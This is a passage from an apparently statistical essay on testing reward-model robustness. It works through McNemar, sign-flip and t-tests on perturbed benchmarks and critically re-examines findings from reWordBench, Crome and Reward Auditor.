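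For example, suppose that on 400 items one model has 24 losses and 8 gains, a drop of 4 points with an uncorrected McNemar p-value of 0.005. Another has 18 losses and 10 gains, a drop of 2 points with a p-value of 0.13. Some of the items changed in both models:

| What happened | Items | $E_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first model lost the item | 14 | 1 |
| Only the second model gained it | 6 | 1 |
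| Only the second model lost it | 8 | −1 |
| Only the first model gained it | 4 | −1 |
| Both lost it or both gained it | 14 | 0 |
| Neither changed | 354 | 0 |

The difference between the two drops is (14 + 6 − 8 − 4)/400, or 2 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval is −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the data do not show that the first model is more sensitive, even though only its drop is significant. If no item had changed for both models, the standard error would have been 1.9 points.

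Comparing drops therefore takes more data than detecting one. If two models each flip on 10% of the items, but not the same ones, detecting a 2-point difference between their drops takes twice as many items as detecting a 2-point drop in one of them. The same formula applies when comparing two perturbations of one model, using the items to which both apply. McNemar's test no longer works, because an item that one model loses and the other gains counts as 2 or −2. The sign-flip test and the paired bootstrap still work.

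### When a less accurate model has a smaller drop

Wu and colleagues' main remedy for fragile reward models rests on a comparison of drops. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase the responses in a training set called HelpSteer2, and trained a reward model to minimize

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the model's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, $s$ is the score in the training data and $\tilde y$ is the paraphrase. The second term, weighted by α = 10, penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. They compared this "regularized" model with one trained in the standard way.

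On Chat Hard, the RewardBench section with subtle differences between responses, the average drop across transformations fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. The paper's abstract describes this as roughly halving the degradation. But accuracy on the original items also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. A drop is a difference between two accuracies, so it can shrink because the model does better on transformed items or because it does worse on the originals:

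| Section | Change in original accuracy | Change in transformed accuracy | Change in drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −3.1 | +4.3 | −7.4 |
| Chat Hard | −4.2 | +3.6 | −7.9 |
| Safety | −5.7 | −2.2 | −3.4 |
| Reasoning | −1.7 | +3.2 | −4.9 |

(The columns don't always add up because of rounding.) More than half of the improvement on Chat Hard comes from lower accuracy on the original items. In the safety section, the regularized model was less accurate both before and after the transformations, yet its drop was smaller. Wu and colleagues warn that a robust but inaccurate model would be useless, and they put more weight on the transformed accuracy because overfitting may inflate the original accuracy. On that measure, the regularized model is better in three of the four sections. The penalty may explain some of the lost accuracy, because a model can also reduce the penalty by giving all responses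 similar scores.

The 7.9-point improvement on Chat Hard is probably not due to chance in the choice of items. Chat Hard has 456 items, and if 30% of preferences flipped under a typical transformation, and the two models flipped on unrelated items, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points. But the table contains only one model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researchers trained the models again.

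Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy on Chat Hard by 6.6 points in the standard model and 6.4 in the regularized one, a difference of one item out of 456. The similarity is surprising because the regularized model was trained on paraphrases. It doesn't show that the training was useless against them, because at a flip rate of 15% in each model, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 5 points either way. In the safety section, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 11.8 points in the standard model and 3.9 in the regularized one.

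Another way to account for different starting accuracies is to express each drop as a percentage of the original accuracy. On Chat Hard, the drops are then 23.5% for the standard model and 13.1% for the regularized one, so the conclusion stays the same. It can change in other cases, since a fall from 90% to 80% is larger in percentage points than a fall from 60% to 52% but smaller relative to the original accuracy.

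Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, compared their training method, Crome, with an earlier method, RRM, by the percentage of its accuracy that each lost on reWordBench. The benchmark had not been released, so they rebuilt it with advice from its creators. Crome lost 19.78% of its accuracy and RRM lost 21.54%. Their accuracies on RewardBench, before the transformations, were 87.8% and 82.5%, so the drops were almost the same in percentage points, at about 17.4 and 17.8.

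Srivastava and colleagues also report that Crome did better under 21 of 23 transformations. A model that starts 5 points ahead will usually stay ahead if both models lose about the same amount, so this count mostly reflects Crome's higher accuracy before the transformations. The 21 results are also not independent, because the transformations alter the same items.

### When the top model changes

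Comparing drops also helps judge claims about rankings. Two models change places if the higher-ranked model's drop exceeds the other's by more than the original gap between them.

In reWordBench, the most accurate of the seven reward models lost first place under 18 of 28 transformations, but the original gaps at the top were tiny. To the nearest point, three models scored 92% on all the original items, and three scored 96% on the Python items. Those two sets cover nine of the 28 transformations. As a rough benchmark, if three models were equally good and each transformation put them in random order, the original leader would lose first place two thirds of the time, or under about 19 of the 28 transformations. The count of 18 is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is wrong.

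Some individual changes are far too large to be chance. GRM-Llama3.2-3B and GRM-Llama3-8B both start at 92%, but when the prompt is in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, the smaller model still gets 66% right and the larger one only 19%. Such cases support Wu and colleagues' doubts about RewardBench's ranking better than the count does, because the count treats a 47-point difference the same as a reversal by one item.

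### One test for all the models

With many models, a researcher may first want to know whether they differ at all. Mandujano Reyes recommends a single "omnibus" test, which treats a score as the sum of an average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and a remainder. The test statistic is

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between models}}{\text{remaining variation}}$$

where each part is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, $K-1$ for $K$ models and $(n-1)(K-1)$ for the remainder. With two models, $F$ is the square of the drop or difference divided by its paired standard error (apart from using $n-1$ instead of $n$). In the simulation with four equally good models, the omnibus test gave a false alarm 5.2% of the time.

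The method can also compare robustness. The researcher replaces each score with the difference between the item's scores before and after the perturbation, then tests whether all the models have the same true drop. The test does not identify which models differ, so the researcher still has to compare pairs and correct for the number of comparisons.

In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six language models on exam questions, accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The omnibus test gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for a version that ignored which question each score came from. Five pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three still did after Holm's correction. In a different statistical model of the same data, which added effects for the exam's subjects, only two of these three differences were significant; the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off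 of 0.0033.

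## Testing changes in the model's scores

Suppose a perturbation shrinks a reward model's score gap on one item from 3 to 0.1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the model's confidence that the chosen response is better falls from 95% to 52%, but the item still counts as right. On another item, the gap goes from 0.1 to −0.1, so confidence falls only from 52% to 48%, but the item now counts as wrong. A test on right-or-wrong results ignores the first change and counts the second. A test on the scores uses the size of every change, so it can detect damage that hasn't yet reversed any preference.

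### From score gaps to a p-value

Zang, Wei and colleagues propose such a test in *Reward Auditor*. They convert each item's score gap into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and call the result the model's confidence. They then subtract the confidence after the perturbation from the confidence before it. If $\Delta_i$ is this fall for item $i$, $\bar\Delta$ the average fall over $N$ items and $s$ the standard deviation of the falls, then

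$$t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad e = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s}$$

The first quantity is the paired t statistic, which grows with the number of items. The second is the standardized effect (Cohen's $d$ for paired data), which does not.

The p-value comes from a sign-flip permutation test with $B$ random sets of signs. If $k$ of them give a $t$ at least as large as the observed one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

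Without the added ones, the p-value could be exactly zero, and the test would give slightly too many false alarms (5.9% instead of 5% with 100 random draws).

Here is the calculation for six invented items:

| Item | Gap before | Gap after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
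| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.09 |
| 6 | −1 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The model gets the same five items right both times, so no item flips and McNemar's test has no data. The scores fall by 0.108 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.116, so $e$ is 0.93 and $t$ is 2.29.

With six items there are only 64 ways to choose the signs, few enough to check them all. The observed falls add up to 0.65. Only two other choices give a total at least as large: making every sign positive (0.83) and making only item 1 negative (0.69). The one-sided p-value is therefore 3/64, or 0.047, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.094. With 999 random draws, $k$ would be about 47 and the one-sided p-value about 0.048.

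Zang and colleagues test ten perturbations per model, so they also correct for multiple testing with a weighted version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This version divides the ordinary threshold by the estimated probability that the perturbation is harmless. With four significant results out of ten, the ordinary threshold is 0.02. If changes to the responses have an estimated 50% chance of being harmless, their threshold rises to 0.04. The weighting makes it easier to detect effects in a group of perturbations that seems harmful as a whole.

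Zang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the false discovery rate, but the limit is loose when there are few tests. For ten tests, the limit is at least about 39%, so the proof doesn't guarantee a rate of 5%. The procedure may do much better in practice.

### How many items each kind of test needs

A test on scores can need far fewer items than a test on accuracy. Suppose a model's gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gets 90% of items right. A perturbation lowers the gaps by 0.1 on average, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. Accuracy then falls by 2.9 points and about 5% of items flip, similar to Model A's results. Detecting the change with 80% power takes about 470 items with McNemar's test and about 70 with a paired t-test on the gaps.

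A test of accuracy can also have more power than a test of the average gap. If a perturbation moves gaps up and down at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average gap stays the same, so a test of the average has no power to detect the effect. But accuracy falls by 2.6 points, because more items have gaps just above zero than just below it. Converting gaps to confidence reduces this problem, because an item with a positive gap loses more confidence when the gap shrinks than it gains when the gap grows by the same amount.

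For a test on accuracy, the perturbation only has to keep the better response better, but for a test on scores, it should also keep it better by the same amount. Translating both answers to an English question into Chinese may leave their order unchanged, but a user who can't read Chinese would find both nearly useless, so a smaller gap between their scores might be correct.

### Scales and standardized effects

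Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by four changes none of its preferences, but it can hide a fall in confidence. If the gap between two responses' scores shrinks from 2 to 1.5, confidence falls by 6 points. After the multiplication, the same gap shrinks from 8 to 6, and confidence falls by only 0.2 points because it is close to 100% both times. A model with a wide range of scores can therefore look more stable than an otherwise identical model with a narrow range.

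Zang and colleagues compare models whose scores come from very different calculations. For a language model judge, the score is the log-probability of the answer "A" or "B", so the conversion gives the judge's probability for its verdict. For a DPO-trained model, the implicit reward contains a multiplier that can differ between models. Wu and colleagues have a similar difficulty when they plot score changes in reWordBench, because they map each score to the range from 0 to 1 with the same S-shaped function.

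Dividing the average by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between models if it is done on the raw gaps, because any multiplier appears in both and cancels out. This doesn't work if the gaps are converted to confidence first. An analyst who wants to compare models can calculate the standardized effect from the raw gaps, or estimate each model's scale from separate labelled pairs before converting.

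A standardized effect also doesn't show how many points confidence fell. An effect of 0.5 could be a fall of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2, or a fall of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20. Zang and colleagues publish only standardized effects, so readers can't tell these cases apart. The average fall with a confidence interval would be more useful.

Their decision rule mixes two units, probability and standard deviations. They define a model as suitable for a perturbation if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin $m$, which is a difference in probability. But the rule rejects a model if the p-value is below the significance level and the standardized effect is above $m$. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and confidence falls by 1 percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The model is suitable by definition, but its standardized effect is 0.5,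 ten times the margin. A consistent rule would reject a model if the whole confidence interval for the average fall lies above $m$.

### An audit of 26 models

Zang and colleagues applied the test to 26 models on the five subsets of RM-Bench. Five perturbations add noise to the prompt and five rewrite the responses. In the chat subset, their table marks these numbers of models as significantly less confident:

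| Change to the prompt | Models | Change to the responses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 2 | Longer version | 4 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 3 | Markdown | 9 |
| Typos | 11 | Translation, longer, with Markdown | 11 |
| Random username | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Random web link | 13 | Translation | 22 |

The paper states that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of perturbation. This doesn't match its table, where 22 models have at least one significant result but only 15 have one for each kind of perturbation.

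They also conclude that changes to the responses are a greater risk than noise in the prompt, but synonyms and translation account for the whole difference. Over all ten perturbations, 66 of 130 results are significant for changes to the responses, compared with 41 of 130 for prompt noise. Without synonyms and translation, 31% of the results for changes to the responses are significant, compared with 32% for prompt noise.

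The rewritten responses probably did not always keep their meaning. In the published example for synonyms, the original wrongly describes flæskesteg, a pork dish, as a "roast beef dish". The rewritten version corrects the error by calling it roasted pork belly. If this was a rejected response with a planted error, a drop in the model's confidence was justified. In the example for longer versions, the original correctly says that the 23rd of a month is a Tuesday, but the longer version says it is a Wednesday. Two examples don't show how common such errors are, but a score test will register every one of them, even when the preference stays the same.

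The significance markers are puzzling too. All models scored the same chat items, so a larger standardized effect should nearly always have a smaller p-value. But Qwen3-8B's effect of 0.109 has a marker, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2's effect of 0.192 doesn't. On 129 items, the uncorrected p-values would be about 0.11 and 0.015. Different weights in the multiple-testing correction might explain this, but the paper doesn't give them.

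Models did much better in mathematics and code than in chat or safety. Of 260 results per subset, 28 were significant in mathematics and 16 in code, compared with 107 in chat, 113 for safety prompts that only sound dangerous and 90 for dangerous ones. The mathematics subset is about four times as large as the chat subset, so the test could detect smaller effects in mathematics, which makes the low count there more convincing. Results also depended on the benchmark, as longer responses significantly lowered the confidence of 4 models on RM-Bench's chat items but of 20 on RewardBench's.

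### Rises in confidence

The test is one-sided, so a rise in confidence can never be significant. Zang and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they want to find weaknesses, and they argue that no action is needed when a perturbation has no effect or raises confidence.

Their safety results show why that can be a mistake. On prompts that only sound dangerous, where the right response is to help, adding a random web link to the prompt lowered URM-LLaMa-3-8B's confidence in that response, with a standardized effect of 0.90. On prompts that really are dangerous, where the right response is to refuse, the link raised its confidence, with an effect of −0.49. The link therefore seems to have pushed the model towards refusals in both cases. The one-sided test detects a problem only in the first subset, but a two-sided test would have detected both effects.

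### A puzzling disagreement with the t-test

Zang and colleagues prefer sign flips to a t-test because the changes in confidence are often far from normally distributed. But the t-test only requires the average change to be roughly normal, which is usually true with 129 items unless a few extreme ones dominate. So the two methods should give similar p-values, especially when the sign-flip test uses the t statistic. Even for the six invented items, the one-sided t-test gives 0.035, close to the sign-flip test's 0.047.

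Larger comparisons support this. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (2019) calculated more than 500 million p-values from simulated scores of search systems. The t-test and the permutation test largely agreed, and both kept the false-alarm rate close to its nominal level. *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) also found that the two tests tend to agree.

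Yet the t-test and the sign-flip test disagree badly in *Reward Auditor*. Zang and colleagues compared both with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the changes instead of their sizes. For each perturbation, they calculated the rank correlation across models between each test's p-values and the Wilcoxon test's. The sign-flip test's correlation was above 0.85 under all ten perturbations. The t-test's correlation was never above 0.71, and it was −0.02 for the longer Markdown translation.

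One possible explanation is that they used a two-sided t-test, which gives small p-values to large rises as well as large falls. The published chat effects allow a rough check. For quotation marks, a ranking of the 26 models by the absolute size of the effect has a correlation of 0.43 with the one-sided ranking, close to the reported 0.36. But for the longer Markdown translation the same calculation gives 0.83, so a two-sided test can't explain the reported −0.02. A mistake in the code or the data seems more likely than a failure of the t-test.

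The Wilcoxon test is also a questionable standard here, because it doesn't test the average. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* found it unreliable for hypotheses about averages, and its false alarms increased with the sample size. The other 2019 study concluded that it was more powerful than the t-test, but that helps only if the researcher wants to test what the Wilcoxon test measures.

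None of this undermines the sign-flip test. Its p-values hardly changed when Zang and colleagues replaced the t statistic with a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme changes, so a few extreme items probably don't explain the results. But the comparison gives no reason to avoid the t-test, which is simpler and gives a confidence interval.

### When a change in scores matters

If a developer uses a reward model just to choose between responses, only the order of the scores matters. Halving every gap between scores would not change any choice, including the choice of the best of $n$ responses. A smaller gap is still a warning, because a further perturbation could reverse it more easily.

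In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from the size of the differences between its responses' scores, so it learns slowly if they all score about the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports an experiment in which a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little improved a language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Halving every gap between scores cuts their variance to a quarter without affecting accuracy. Some training methods rescale the scores to a fixed spread, which would undo a uniform halving but not a change that affects only some responses.

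When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats of the mathematics items, the scores of the chosen responses fell sharply and those of the rejected responses rose. They warn that drastic score changes could make reinforcement learning unstable even when accuracy barely changes.

### Do confidence changes predict worse training?

Zang and colleagues tested this directly with ten of the reward models, five with low risk on the chat audit and five with high risk. With each one they trained two language models from the same starting point. One trained on clean prompts. The other trained on perturbed prompts, with instructions to write in the altered styles. A GPT model then compared the two on 100 prompts. (The paper names GPT-4o in one place and GPT-5 in another.)

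The version from perturbed training won less often when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between risk and win rate. The rank correlation between the change in the reward model's accuracy and win rate was only −0.261 (p = 0.47). Zang and colleagues conclude that confidence predicts trouble in training far better than accuracy does.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be. With only ten models, the approximate 95% intervals for the correlations overlap, at −0.97 to −0.56 for confidence and −0.77 to 0.44 for accuracy. The choice of models also favours confidence, because picking models from both ends of the risk scale and leaving out the middle strengthens a correlation with risk, but not necessarily one with the change in accuracy. If the ten were the five lowest-risk and five highest-risk models of the 26, a correlation of about −0.78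 among all 26 would typically appear as −0.88 among the ten.

Much of the correlation could also come from a single difference between the two groups. If all five low-risk models did better than all five high-risk ones, the expected rank correlation would be −0.76 even if risk did not predict performance within either group. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as their training data. The language models were trained on the same chat dataset that supplied the risk scores.

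The accuracy figures in the comparison are themselves hard to believe. These are some of the published chat results for the two measures:

| Model and perturbation | Standardized effect | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, translation | 0.741 | 0.000 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, translation | 0.550 | 0.008 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, quotation marks | −0.006 | 0.186 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct-v1.0, quotation marks | 0.047 | 0.512 |

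A test on accuracy can miss changes like those in the first two rows, where confidence fell markedly while accuracy changed by one item or none. The last row is very strange. Just putting quotation marks around the prompt changed accuracy by 0.512, a net change of 66 items out of 129, yet the average confidence barely moved. In reWordBench, quotation marks around the prompt and both responses never changed a model's accuracy by more than 3.6 points. Zang and colleagues label the figures "accuracy improvements", but a rise of 51 points seems even less plausible than a fall. If these figures contain errors, the weak correlation of −0.261 is little evidence about accuracy as a predictor.

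The outcome also measures stability rather than quality. A reward model that produced equally bad language models from clean and perturbed training would get a win rate of about 50%, the same as one that produced two equally excellent models. Accuracy on the original items seems informative about quality. Malik and colleagues (2026) report in *RewardBench 2* that accuracy on their benchmark correlates highly with results in both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning. They studied accuracy itself, not its change under a perturbation, so their result doesn't contradict the low correlation in *Reward Auditor*. Researchers could test the two predictors more fairly by choosing reward models at random, rechecking the accuracy figures, and comparing the trained language models with a common opponent.
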